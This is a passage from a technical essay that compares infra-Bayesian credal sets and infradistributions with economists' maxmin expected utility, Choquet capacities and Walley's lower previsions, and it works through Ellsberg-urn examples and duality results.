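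Gilboa and Schmeidler defend the weaker axiom by arguing that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and that such a mixture is less likely to reverse their preference. They also object that full independence ignores hedging. Under uncertainty aversion, mixing two equally good acts, such as the bets on black and on yellow, may improve on both but never makes things worse. A Bayesian who is indifferent between two acts is also indifferent to mixing them. According to Gilboa and Marinacci, C contains a single distribution exactly when an equal mixture of two equally good acts is always exactly as good as either.

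### From preferences to a set of priors

The proof builds a functional I, which assigns a number to each act, and then shows that I is a lower expectation. For constant acts, certainty-independence is the usual independence axiom for lotteries, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the utility function u. Continuity and monotonicity ensure that every act f is exactly as good as some lottery, and the value of f is the utility of that lottery. By monotonicity, this value depends only on the utilities a(s) = u(f(s)) that f yields in each state, so it can be written as I(a).

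Certainty-independence gives I two properties. For any number λ ≥ 0 and any constant k,

I(λa) = λ · I(a) and I(a + k) = I(a) + k

The first equation comes from mixing an act with a lottery of utility 0, which scales all the act's utilities down by the same factor. The utility of the act's equivalent lottery shrinks by that factor too, and under the axiom the two remain equally good. Mixing with other lotteries gives the second equation, called *translation invariance*.

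Uncertainty aversion makes I concave. If I(a) = I(b), the axiom says directly that the equal mixture is worth at least as much as either act. If a is worth more than b, one can add the difference to b in every state, apply the axiom to the two equally good acts, and remove the addition again by translation invariance. The result is

I(½a + ½b) ≥ ½ · I(a) + ½ · I(b)

for all a and b. Together with the scaling property, this gives I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b), and mathematicians call such a functional *superlinear*.

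The last step finds the priors. Let b be the utilities of an act with a positive value I(b). The convex set D₁ consists of all a with I(a) > 1. The convex set D₂ consists of everything that lies below the constant 1 or below b/I(b) in every state, together with all mixtures of these. No member of D₂ has a value above 1, so the two sets do not overlap, and by a separation theorem a flat surface lies between them. This surface corresponds to a weighted sum of the utilities across states. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution P_b. Under P_b, the expected utility of b is I(b), and every act a has an expected utility of at least I(a). For the bet on red or yellow, for example, P_b describes the urn with sixty black balls. The set C is the closed convex hull of the distributions P_b for all b, and I(a) is the minimum of E_P[a] over C.

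A similar separation argument proves that C is unique. If a second closed convex set C′ gave the same ranking, one of the two sets would contain a distribution outside the other. Some act would then have a lower minimum expected utility over that set than over the other, so the two sets would rank the act differently against some lottery.

Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proved in 2004 that, without the uncertainty aversion axiom, the value of an act is a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over a set of priors, with weights that may vary from act to act. Truman Bewley kept full independence but dropped the requirement that the decision maker can rank any two acts. Under his axioms, f is at least as good as g only when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, so two acts are unranked if each does better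 under some distribution. A set of priors can therefore arise without pessimism, and uncertainty aversion is the axiom that makes the decision maker value each act by its lowest expected utility over the set.

### Beliefs that do not add up

Schmeidler had already proposed another answer to Ellsberg in 1982, *Choquet expected utility*. In this theory, the decision maker has one measure of belief, but it need not be additive. A *capacity* v gives every event a number from 0 (for the impossible event) to 1 (for the certain one), and never gives a larger event a smaller number. For the urn, one can set v(red) = 1/3, v(black) = v(yellow) = 0, v(black or yellow) = 2/3, and 1/3 for each of the other two pairs. Gustave Choquet's integral then works down from an act's best state. If the act pays x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃ in states 1, 2 and 3, its value is

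(x₁ − x₂) · v({1}) + (x₂ − x₃) · v({1, 2}) + x₃

An act that pays 3 on red, 2 on yellow and 1 on black is worth 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 5/3. Its lower expectation is also 5/3, which it reaches when all sixty balls of unknown colour are black.

Schmeidler's characteristic axiom restricts independence to *comonotonic* acts, meaning that no act in the comparison pays more in state s than in state t while another pays less in s than in t. The bets on black and on yellow are not comonotonic, so the axiom allows them to hedge each other. Certainty-independence is weaker than Schmeidler's axiom because a constant act is comonotonic with every act.

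The two theories coincide when the Choquet decision maker is averse to uncertainty. Schmeidler proved that a Choquet decision maker is averse to uncertainty exactly when v is *convex*, meaning that v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. The Choquet value of an act is then its lowest expectation over the *core* of v, the set of distributions that give every event at least the probability v assigns to it.

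Outside this overlap, each theory covers cases that the other cannot. With v(black) = v(yellow) = 1/2 and v(black or yellow) = 2/3, a Choquet decision maker prefers either ambiguous colour to red and dislikes mixing them, which no worst-case rule allows. Conversely, Gilboa and Marinacci describe someone who faces three states and knows only that state 2 is at least twice as likely as state 3. The set of distributions with p₂ ≥ 2p₃ is not the core of any capacity. The lowest probabilities of the events imply only that p₃ is at most 1/3, so the core also contains (2/3, 0, 1/3), in which state 2 is impossible. An act that gains 1 in state 2 and loses 2 in state 3 therefore has a worst-case expectation of 0 over the original set but a Choquet value of −2/3. A credal set can record how the probabilities of different events are related, as well as the bounds on each event that a capacity records.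 Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be arbitrary credal sets, so maxmin expected utility is their closest counterpart among the economists' theories.

### What does the set of priors mean?

Gilboa and Schmeidler interpreted C in two ways. It can be a generalised prior, the beliefs of someone with too little information to settle on one distribution. It can also be the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case the axioms support Wald's rule. The theorem itself starts from preferences, not from beliefs or information, and derives a set that reproduces those preferences.

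Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, object that the theorem does not justify reading C as what the decision maker knows, because the model leaves out the decision maker's information. Their own model includes this information by having people rank pairs (P, f), where P is the set of distributions consistent with the available information and f is an act. With axioms parallel to those of 1989, the value of a pair is the lower expectation of f over a set φ(P), which may differ from P. Two more axioms ensure that φ(P) lies inside P. The first requires that a person with precise probabilities care only about the resulting probability of each outcome. The second requires that if f is at least as good as g under every distribution in P, it is at least as good under P as a whole.

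These axioms allow φ(P) to be all of P, a single distribution, or anything in between. Under further axioms, φ(P) is a copy of P shrunk towards its *Steiner point*, a kind of geometric centre, and the value of f is

ε · (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − ε) · (expected utility at the centre of P)

where ε, between 0 and 1, measures the person's aversion to imprecise information. In Ellsberg's urn, P contains every probability of black from 0 to 2/3, and its centre is 1/3. A person with ε = 1/2 behaves as if the probability lay between 1/6 and 1/2. This person makes the usual choices, and finds a bet on black exactly as good as a lottery with a known 1/6 chance of winning. An economist who applied the 1989 theorem to these preferences would recover the range from 1/6 to 1/2, although the person knows that the urn may contain no black balls at all.

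Gajdos and colleagues also use the model to derive uncertainty aversion from a dislike of imprecise information, with the help of some auxiliary axioms. A smaller set of distributions is not always better news, because it may contain only a distribution that makes the worst state certain. Their definition of "more precise" therefore compares only sets that agree on the probabilities of certain broad events and on what may happen within each of them, but differ in the information they give about how those events are connected.

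Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that the difficulty affects representation theorems generally. In his view, they redescribe a class of behaviour compactly but don't explain it. He argues that C can be too large or too small to represent a person's beliefs. It is too large for someone who is certain that a die is fair, but who likes bets on dice less than lotteries with stated odds and values each bet at the average of its three worst faces. This value is the lower expectation over all distributions that give no face a probability above 1/3, so the theorem yields a large set even though the person has no doubt about the die. To show that C can be too small, Nehring cites a result of Marciano Siniscalchi that a maxmin rule is often equivalent to a mixture of worst and best cases over a larger set. In the urn, putting weight 3/4 on the worst case and 1/4 on the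 best, with the probability of black anywhere from 0 to 2/3, gives every act the same value as the worst case over the range from 1/6 to 1/2.

Siniscalchi has also tried to give the individual priors a behavioural meaning. His 2006 paper *Plausible Priors* identifies them through classes of acts that do not hedge one another. Within each class, a person chooses like a Bayesian with one particular prior. The theory therefore applies only to preferences under which acts can be divided into such classes.

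Nehring starts from the beliefs. His decision maker has a set of reasonable priors and, like Bewley's, initially ranks two acts only if all the priors agree. If the decision maker must nevertheless choose consistently from every list of options, is averse to ambiguity, and responds only to the beliefs, then under some technical conditions the only possible rule is maxmin expected utility over exactly the original set. Shrinking the set towards a centre violates the requirement to respond only to the beliefs, because the centre depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For a colour in an urn of unknown composition, the central probability is 1/2 with two possible colours and 1/4 with four. With ε = 1/2, a bet on the colour is worth 1/4 in the first urn and 1/8 in the second, although its lower expectation is 0 in both. Gajdos and colleagues regard the freedom to value these bets differently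 as an advantage, since people may well prefer the urn with two colours. They are probably right about how people choose. Nehring's objection matters more for a theory of how an agent ought to choose, although he himself thinks that a fully rational agent would give up consistency across lists of options.

### The infra-Bayesian starting point

Infra-Bayesianism starts with the set, which serves as a hypothesis about the environment. Diffractor and Vanessa list three requirements for maximin choice over such hypotheses to work. Updating on evidence should not make the agent regret its earlier plan. Two hypotheses that never differ in any relevant way should count as one. The theory should also be able to represent environments that respond to the agent's policy. These requirements constrain the mathematics of hypotheses and updates, and they assume the maximin rule.

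The founding text justifies the rule by a guarantee that the agent's expected reward is at least the policy's lower expectation if the true environment belongs to the set. This is correct, but every policy has such a guarantee, so it doesn't show that the agent should choose the policy with the highest one. Another policy might guarantee slightly less and do far better in most of the environments that the hypothesis allows. Preferring the highest guarantee needs an argument of the kind that Gilboa and Schmeidler tried to give.

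By Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, any agent that maximises a lower expectation over a fixed credal set satisfies the first five axioms. So does an agent with a prior over several such sets, because this is equivalent to using one combined set. Such agents therefore rank acts consistently, never choose an act that is worse in every state, and depart from Bayesian theory only in how they treat hedging. Anyone who accepts the other axioms but rejects these agents' choices must reject uncertainty aversion.

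The set in the theorem is whichever one reproduces the agent's preferences, so the theorem does not show that an agent should take the worst case over the set that is its hypothesis. An agent that took its hypothesis to be true but used Gajdos and colleagues' formula with ε = 1/2 would also satisfy the axioms. Their formula is an infra-Bayesian value for a prior that gives weight ε to the hypothesis P and weight 1 − ε to the hypothesis that consists only of P's centre. In the urn, an agent that gives weight 1/2 to "black has probability 1/3" and weight 1/2 to "black has some probability from 0 to 2/3" ranks all bets on a single draw like an agent with one hypothesis, the range from 1/6 to 1/2. The two agents can rank bets differently after further draws, because only the first has two hypotheses between which evidence can shift weight. What an infra-Bayesian agent learns therefore depends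 on how it divides its uncertainty between the prior and the sets, which its preferences at a single moment cannot reveal.

A theorem that starts from a given set is more useful here. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, by Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler (2010), uses two rankings, one for comparisons that the decision maker can defend to anybody and one for the choices that must be made anyway. Its axioms represent both with the same set of priors, the defensible ranking by unanimity and the actual choices by the maximin rule. The main axiom, *caution*, requires the decision maker to choose a lottery over an act unless the act is defensibly at least as good. If a lottery is worth less than the act's lower expectation, the act is better under every prior. If the lottery is worth more, it is better than the act under at least one prior, so caution favours the lottery. The act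 must therefore be worth exactly its lower expectation. If "defensible" means "true under every distribution that the hypothesis allows", this gives the infra-Bayesian rule for a single credal set. But caution is close to the maximin conclusion itself, as Nehring notes, and an agent that is willing to gamble on the part of the world it cannot model has no reason to accept it.

The founding infra-Bayesian texts contain no such preference axioms. The closest result in them is Appel and Kosoy's analogue of Wald's complete class theorem. Brittany Gelb's later introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, motivates the theory with the bettor who loses to Omega and then generalises reinforcement learning.

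Axioms for the worst-case rule, such as those Kosoy and Pathak cite, cover only part of infra-Bayesianism. Infradistributions that do not come from a credal set can violate certainty-independence, as can the *variational preferences* that economists introduced later. When the set of distributions depends on the policy, the axioms do not apply in their original form, because an act in Anscombe and Aumann's setting does not influence which state occurs.

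## Is a credal set in infra-Bayesianism the same thing as Walley's lower prevision?

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived a credal set from a complete ranking of acts. In his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, Peter Walley derived one from the bets a person is willing to accept, which requires less than a complete ranking. Appel and Kosoy identify crisp infradistributions (those given by a credal set) with Walley's "lower previsions". This identification is exact when there are finitely many states, but needs some qualifications when there are infinitely many.

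### From acceptable bets to prices

A *gamble* is a bounded function that assigns a reward, possibly negative, to every state. Bruno de Finetti asked people to name one fair price for each gamble, at which they would either buy or sell it. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, credits Cedric Smith and Peter Williams with allowing two prices. For example, someone might pay at most 0.30 for a bet that yields 1 if an event occurs, but demand at least 0.70 to sell it. Between the two prices, they have no obligation to trade.

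Walley's theory can be built from the set D of gambles that a person is disposed to accept, which are called *desirable*. Wheeler lists four axioms for D. A person should reject any gamble that can lose but cannot win, and accept any gamble that cannot lose. They should also accept every positive multiple of a gamble they accept, and the sum of any two gambles they accept. The last two axioms assume that rewards are measured in utility, so that doubling the stakes doesn't change whether a gamble is acceptable.

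The *lower prevision* of a gamble f is the highest price a person would pay for it:

lower prevision of f = the supremum of all μ for which f − μ is in D

The upper prevision of a gamble f is the lowest price at which an agent would sell it. Selling f for μ is the same as buying −f for −μ, so the upper prevision of f is minus the lower prevision of −f, and the theory can be written using only one of the two.

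In practice, people price only a few gambles, and their prices may conflict. Suppose a bettor facing Ellsberg's urn, in which 30 of the 90 balls are red, would pay 1/3 for a bet on red and 3/4 for a bet on black or yellow. Buying both costs 13/12 and returns 1 whatever colour is drawn. Prices *avoid sure loss* if no finite sequence of transactions is certain to lose money, as *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, III. Marginalization* (2023) states the condition.

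*Coherence* is stricter than avoiding sure loss. Suppose the bettor would pay 1/3 for a bet on red, 2/9 for black and 1/2 for red or black. These prices avoid sure loss, because someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 would accept all three. But buying the first two bets means paying 5/9 for red or black, so the bettor is already willing to pay more than 1/2. Prices are coherent if none is lower than the price implied by a combination of the others. For bets on events, *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) gives an equivalent test: for each event, some distribution must give that event a probability equal to its price and every other event a probability at least equal to its price. The example fails because any distribution that gives red at least 1/3 and black at least 2/9 gives red or black at least 5/9, which is more than 1/2.

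When the gambles form a linear space, so that sums and multiples of priced gambles also have prices, a lower prevision P is coherent exactly when it satisfies three conditions for all gambles f and g and every λ > 0:

P(f) ≥ inf f

P(f + g) ≥ P(f) + P(g)

P(λf) = λ · P(f)

So P(f + k) = P(f) + k for any constant k. The functional I in Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof has all these properties, so an economist's maxmin value and Walley's buying price are mathematically the same kind of object.

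### Natural extension

*Natural extension* takes a person's stated judgements and works out the prices to which they are already committed, without adding any further opinion. Suppose the bettor considers 1/3 a fair price for the bet on red and judges black to be at least half as probable as yellow. Let R, B and Y be the bets that pay 1 on red, black and yellow. The bettor then accepts R − 1/3 and 1/3 − R, because the price is fair in both directions, and 2B − Y, because of the comparison. A third of a unit of each of the last two gives

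(1/3)(1/3 − R) + (1/3)(2B − Y) = B − 2/9

Both sides equal -2/9 if the ball is red or yellow and 7/9 if it is black. The bettor is therefore committed to paying up to 2/9 for the bet on black, although neither judgement includes a price for it. No combination of the judgements can justify a higher price, because probabilities of 1/3 for red, 2/9 for black and 4/9 for yellow satisfy both judgements and give the bet an expected value of 2/9.

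The credal set gives the same answer. The distributions that satisfy both judgements have P(red) = 1/3 and P(black) between 2/9 and 2/3, so the lower expectation of the bet on black is 2/9. The first calculation optimises over combinations of accepted gambles, and this one minimises over distributions. For finitely many states, they are dual linear programmes with the same optimal value. If the judgements were inconsistent, some combination of accepted gambles would produce a sure loss, and the credal set would be empty.

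De Finetti had already proved that the probabilities of some events confine the probability of a further event to an interval. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) compares his theory with Walley's on this point. De Finetti's bettor must price a bet on the further event at a single value, which can be any in the interval, while Walley's bettor keeps the lower end as a buying price and the upper end as a selling price.

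### The lower envelope theorem

Walley's *lower envelope theorem* states that P is a coherent lower prevision on all bounded gambles exactly when there is a nonempty, closed, convex set M of finitely additive probabilities such that, for every gamble f,

P(f) = min over Q in M of E_Q[f]

A *finitely additive* probability adds up over any finite number of disjoint events, but not necessarily over an infinite sequence of them. Each Q corresponds to a *linear prevision*, a coherent assignment in which buying and selling prices are equal, as *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral-statistical reliability balance in scientific inference* (2023) explains.

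One direction is easy, since a minimum of expectations satisfies the three conditions. For the other, let M be the set of all linear previsions that are at least as high as P on every gamble. For each gamble, the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about extending linear functions, guarantees that some member of M equals P on that gamble. Gilboa and Schmeidler's distributions P_b serve the same purpose. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* adds that the extreme points of M are enough to calculate every price. The worked example has two extreme points, which give black probabilities of 2/9 and 2/3.

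The theorem requires prices for gambles because prices for events alone don't determine M, just as capacities cannot express every credal set. In Wheeler's example of a tossed soup can, which may land top up, on its side or top down, two credal sets give every event the same lower and upper probability. But for a gamble that gains 1 if the can lands on its side and loses 1 if it lands top down, the lowest selling price is 0.45 under one set and 0.35 under the other.

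Sets of desirable gambles carry still more information. One bettor may accept the bet on red at a price of exactly 1/3, and another only at prices below 1/3. Both have a lower prevision of 1/3 and hence the same credal set. Wheeler notes that such differences at the boundary matter for conditioning on events of probability zero. According to *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026), Walley's criticisms of credal sets led him to argue for representing uncertainty directly by desirable gambles. Infra-Bayesian texts have no counterpart to sets of desirable gambles.

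### Setting the two definitions side by side

Appel and Kosoy define an infradistribution as a functional h that assigns a value to every bounded continuous function. It must be monotone and concave, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, and it must meet some continuity conditions. It is *crisp* if, for every constant c and every a ≥ 0,

h(c + af) = c + a · h(f)

Walley's three conditions follow, since concavity and scaling give h(f + g) = 2h(½f + ½g) ≥ h(f) + h(g), and monotonicity and h(c) = c give h(f) ≥ inf f. Conversely, if g ≥ f, Walley's conditions give P(g) ≥ P(f) + P(g − f) ≥ P(f), so P is monotone. The other algebraic requirements are equally easy to check.

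A crisp infradistribution and a coherent lower prevision on all gambles differ only on infinite spaces. With finitely many states, every function is bounded and continuous, and every finitely additive probability is countably additive, so the two are the same object, a nonempty closed convex set of distributions.

| | Coherent lower prevision | Crisp infradistribution |
|---|---|---|
| States | Any set | A compact metric space or, in later texts, a Polish space |
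| Functions with a value | All bounded gambles, or any chosen part of them | Bounded continuous functions |
| Probabilities in the set | Finitely additive | Countably additive |
| Two probabilities are close if | They give similar expectations to each of finitely many gambles | They give similar expectations to each of finitely many continuous functions |
| Compactness of the set | Automatic | Automatic on compact spaces, otherwise a separate requirement |

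A *Polish space* is a space where every point can be approximated by points from a countable list, and where no limit points are missing under a suitable choice of distance. The real line and the natural numbers are examples.

Walley allows a lower prevision to be defined on any set of gambles, so on a compact metric space the match can still be made exact by using only the continuous ones. By a theorem of Frigyes Riesz, every linear prevision on the continuous functions comes from exactly one countably additive distribution. A crisp infradistribution is therefore a coherent lower prevision whose domain is the continuous functions.

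The theories differ on discontinuous gambles. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is certain to be 0, so that every continuous function f has the value f(0). A bet pays 1 if the number is exactly 0 and nothing otherwise. A continuous function that never exceeds this payoff can be at most 0 at 0, so natural extension gives the bet a lower prevision of 0. The corresponding set includes finitely additive probabilities that place the number arbitrarily close to 0 but never at it. The only countably additive distribution in the set is concentrated on 0 and gives the bet an expected value of 1.

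The choice of functions also changes which distributions count as close. If a distribution puts all its probability on 0.9, the next on 0.99, the next on 0.999 and so on, the expectation of every continuous function approaches its value at 1. But a bet that pays only if the number is exactly 1 has an expected value of 0 at every step. For learning, Appel prefers to judge closeness by continuous functions, because two environments then count as close if they differ only in the distant future.

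On spaces that aren't compact, Walley's theory allows lower previsions that Appel and Kosoy exclude. If one knows nothing about a natural number, the lower prevision of f is inf f, which is coherent and comes from a closed convex set of ordinary distributions. But the value an infradistribution gives f must depend almost entirely on how f behaves on some compact set, which here means finitely many numbers. Changing f at a single number outside that set can change inf f completely, so no infradistribution represents total ignorance about a natural number.

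A second example is the limit inferior of f(n), the lowest value that f keeps approaching as n grows. It satisfies Walley's three conditions, but every probability in its set gives each number probability zero, which no countably additive distribution can do. Appel discovered that this functional was a counterexample to his earlier proof that functionals and sets correspond. The corrected version requires a stronger form of continuity. The limit inferior fails this new condition because it gives the value 1 to every function that is 0 up to some number N and 1 afterwards, even though these functions shrink towards the constant 0 as N grows.

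Appel considered extending the theory to discontinuous functions but decided against it because this would bring in finitely additive probabilities, which behave strangely and would complicate the proofs. The restriction to continuous functions matters little in the intended application. If an agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, its infinite histories form a compact space, and any bet settled after finitely many steps is continuous.

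### One set of operations under two sets of names

Both theories build new credal sets from old ones. In the table, h, h₁ and h₂ are lower expectations, and K gives a lower expectation K(x) for y at each value of x.

| Operation on credal sets | Value of f | Infra-Bayesian name | Name in Walley's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix sets with weights w₁, w₂, … | w₁h₁(f) + w₂h₂(f) + … | Mixture; used to form a prior | Convex combination |
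| Take the image under a map g | h(f∘g) | Pushforward | Image, or induced lower prevision |
| Compose with conditional sets | h of the function x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·)) | Semidirect product | Marginal extension |
| Intersect | Highest h₁(f₁) + h₂(f₂) with f₁ + f₂ ≤ f | Supremum | Natural extension of both assessments |
| Take the closed convex hull of the union | The smaller of h₁(f) and h₂(f) | Infimum | Lower envelope |
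| Allow every joint distribution with given marginals | Highest h₁(f₁) + h₂(f₂) with f₁(x) + f₂(y) ≤ f(x, y) | Free product | Natural extension of the marginals |

The formula for intersection is natural extension under another name. It adds the first set's lower expectation of f₁ to the second set's lower expectation of f₂, and takes the supremum over all pairs with f₁ + f₂ ≤ f. When the two sets have no distribution in common, using both sets' lower expectations as buying prices leads to a sure loss, and Appel's supremum does not exist.

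Appel calls an intersection a "supremum" because smaller sets contain more information and so rank higher in Appel's order. *Information algebras in the theory of imprecise probabilities* (2021) uses a similar order, in which a larger set of desirable gambles or a higher lower prevision counts as more information. Kosoy prefers to rank larger sets higher. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) does the same, so intersection is the "meet" there, or greatest lower bound, and the closed convex hull is the "join".

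In conditional composition, nature picks a distribution for x and then, once x is known, a distribution for y from the set K(x). The order matters even when that set is the same for every x. In Raiffa's coin example, if x is the coin and y is the unknown colour, his bet has a value of 0, because nature can choose the colour's distribution after the toss. If the order is reversed, the bet has a value of 1/2.

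Programmers have met the same difficulty, since swapping two unrelated lines of code should not change the result. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, restore this property by naming every source of unknown probability. Their programs treat an imprecise coin flip as a variable whose probability is left unspecified. Raiffa's bet then wins with probability 1/2 in either order. This approach suits an urn that someone fills once, while the infra-Bayesian product suits an environment that may respond to what has already happened.

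### Prices, preferences and hypotheses

The same credal set can lead to different behaviour under different decision rules. In Walley's theory, a person prefers f to g only if exchanging g for f is a desirable gamble, which requires the lower prevision of f − g to be at least 0. Every distribution in the set must favour f or be indifferent, as in Bewley's theory. For Ellsberg's urn with no further information, both R − B and B − R have a lower prevision of −1/3, so the bets on red and black are unranked. An agent that maximises lower expectation must rank them, and it prefers red.

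The two theories agree on prices for an agent that owns no bets. Under the maximin rule, such an agent gains by paying μ for f whenever the lower expectation of f − μ is above 0, which means whenever μ is below Walley's buying price. But if the agent already owns the bet on black, adding the bet on yellow raises its lower expectation from 0 to 2/3, so it would pay up to 2/3 for a bet it would otherwise pay nothing for. Walley's bettor is not committed to paying anything for the bet on yellow, because the exchange still amounts to buying that bet alone, and its lower prevision is 0.

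Walley's theory allows incomplete preferences, which accurately describe someone with little information. An agent still has to act, so the theory needs a further rule for choosing among unranked gambles. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) considers four popular ones. Infra-Bayesianism adopts the maximin rule from the start, so it doesn't need a further rule, but it loses the distinction between preferring an option and merely having to pick one.

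Infra-Bayesianism also gives the set a different meaning. Walley's prices describe a person's dispositions, which others can elicit by offering bets and correct if they are incoherent, but the prices are not true or false. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, by contrast, is true if the actual environment belongs to the set. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* describes a closer interpretation within imprecise probability, *Bayesian sensitivity analysis*, which treats the members of the set as candidates for one correct but unknown distribution.

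### Can frequencies define a credal set?

Kosoy has remarked that a credal set can also be the convex hull of limiting frequencies. The usual frequency theory defines the probability of heads as the limit of the proportion of heads in an endless sequence of tosses. Gelb's coin produces runs of doubling length, so this proportion has no limit. It falls to exactly 1/3 at the end of each run of tails and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the runs of heads. It comes arbitrarily close, infinitely often, to every value in between, so the natural credal set allows any probability of heads from 1/3 to 2/3.

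Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) develop this idea into a theory in *Towards A Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*. They show that the values to which the relative frequencies keep returning yield a coherent upper prevision, and hence a credal set. They also prove a converse for finitely many outcomes by constructing a sequence whose relative frequencies keep returning to a prescribed set of probabilities. These results provide a mathematical basis for Kosoy's remark, at least for repeated observations with finitely many outcomes.

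Walley and Terrence Fine worked on a frequentist theory in 1982, nine years before Walley's book. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes their estimate of an event's lower probability. After n observations, the estimate is the lowest relative frequency recorded between observations k(n) and n, where k(n) grows without limit, so early fluctuations eventually drop out. For the doubling coin with k(n) = √n, the estimate is exactly 1/3 for all large n.

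Walley and Fine, however, assumed that independent repetitions of an experiment have a lower probability and showed that their estimate recovers it, in the sense that the lower probability of a large error becomes negligible compared with that of a small one. Fröhlich and colleagues assume only the sequence and define the lower prevision from it. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, return to the statistical question of what it means for data to come from a set of distributions.

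Frequencies alone cannot supply the hypotheses of infra-Bayesian learning theory, because the frequency construction, applied to single outcomes, discards their order. Gelb's alternating coin has the same limiting frequency as a fair one, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict every toss. In Kosoy's example of a world whose even-numbered bits are all 0, the frequency of ones can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and that range does not show which bits are predictable. A credal set over whole histories can express both patterns.

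### Credal sets as partial information

*Domain theory* is a branch of mathematics that computer scientists use to describe unfinished computations. It orders objects by how much information they contain. A program that has so far printed 010 is below every infinite sequence that begins with 010, and a program that has printed nothing is below every infinite sequence.

Appel noticed that credal sets have the same structure. The set of all distributions is at the bottom, single distributions are at the top, and intersecting two overlapping sets combines their information. He proved that, under suitable conditions on the space, infradistributions form a well-behaved kind of domain, in which countably many simpler elements are enough to approximate every element. The infradistributions over such a domain form another domain of the same kind, so a programmer could define data types with this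 sort of uncertainty at any level. Ordinary probability distributions lack this property in the most commonly used classes of domains. Two different distributions cannot be combined into a more informative one the way overlapping credal sets can.

*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) develops a domain-theoretic framework for the established theory. Its conditions on the underlying space are close to Appel's. It requires the space's open sets to form a continuous lattice with a countable base, which holds for every locally compact space with a countable base. Appel requires these two properties and compactness, partly so that the functions he assigns values to are bounded below.

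Edalat and colleagues also allow events to be only partly specified. Appel's treatment covers infradistributions that no credal set can represent, because they also add constants to expected values. Aryal and colleagues say that their infra-Bayesian agent shares the finite-representation perspective of Edalat and colleagues, but the agent calculates with a-measures instead of ordinary probability measures.

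## What do infradistributions beyond credal sets correspond to in economics and finance?

A credal set values an act by its average reward under the worst distribution. A general infradistribution can also rescale that average and add a constant to it. Its members are *a-measures*, pairs (m, b) of a nonnegative measure m and a constant b ≥ 0. The measure gives every state a weight, but the weights need not add up to one. If their total, the *mass*, is λ, then m = λp for some probability distribution p, and the a-measure gives an act with rewards f the value

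m(f) + b = λ · E_p[f] + b

where m(f) is the sum of m(s)f(s) over all states s. (The constant matters for updating, because it stores what the agent expected from possibilities that an observation has since ruled out.) The value of f under an infradistribution H is the worst case over its a-measures:

h(f) = min over (m, b) in H of m(f) + b

Suppose there are two states and two a-measures. A has masses (0.5, 0.5) and constant 0, and B has masses (0.6, 0) and constant 0.4.

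| Rewards in states 1 and 2 | Value under A | Value under B | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Halving the rewards (0, 1) lowers their value under h from 0.4 to 0.25, instead of the 0.2 that a credal set would give. Adding 0.5 in both states to (0, 0.5) raises the value from 0.25 to 0.70, instead of 0.75. No credal set can produce these values. Economists and financial mathematicians had studied functionals like h for years before 2020, and most of Appel's classes of infradistributions match a class they had studied.

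### From the set to the functional and back

Appel requires H to be closed and convex, and to contain (m, b′) whenever it contains (m, b) and b′ is larger than b. These requirements don't restrict the values h can take, because the extra pairs never lower the minimum. The measures in H must also lie in a compact set, which for finitely many states means that their masses are bounded above. The smallest b in H must be 0 and the smallest λ + b must be 1, so that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, as for a probability distribution.

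The functional h is then monotone and concave, because it is a minimum of functions that are linear up to a constant and never decrease in any reward. It is also *Lipschitz*: if no reward changes by more than d, the value changes by at most L · d, where L is the largest mass that the minimum requires. Conversely, every monotone, concave, Lipschitz functional with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 comes from exactly one such set. (Infinite spaces that are not compact also need the compact-set condition that rules out total ignorance about a natural number.)

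*Legendre–Fenchel duality* recovers the set from the functional. For each measure m, let

c(m) = supremum over f of [h(f) − m(f)]

This is the smallest constant that keeps m(f) + c(m) at or above h(f) for every f. The set H consists of all pairs (m, b) with b ≥ c(m). The function h is a surface above the space of reward vectors, and each a-measure (m, b) is a plane whose slopes are the masses of m and whose height at zero reward is b. A concave surface is the lower envelope of the planes that lie on or above it, so taking the minimum over H gives h again. The slopes are nonnegative because h is monotone, and b is nonnegative because h(0) = 0.

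In the example, c(0.5, 0.5) = 0 and c(0.6, 0) = 0.4. Halfway between them, c(0.55, 0.25) = 0.2. For the measure (1, 0), c is infinite because h(f) − f₁ grows without limit as the reward in state 1 falls, so no element of H has this measure. Every point on the lower boundary of H is a mixture of A and B, so those two points are enough to describe it. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built uses the same principle and stores only the corners of the boundary.

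Appel's first version of the theory considered only rewards between 0 and 1. A plane had to stay above h only over that range, and some planes with a negative slope do, so the set included *sa-measures*. These are pairs of a measure and a constant in which the measure may be negative in some states, as long as the constant is large enough to keep every value nonnegative. Including them makes the duality exact, but they are never needed to compute h. Appel dropped them when he extended the theory to all bounded rewards.

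### Classes of infradistributions

Appel names several classes of infradistributions. Each has a condition on h and an equivalent condition on the *minimal* a-measures, which are those whose constant cannot be lowered without leaving H.

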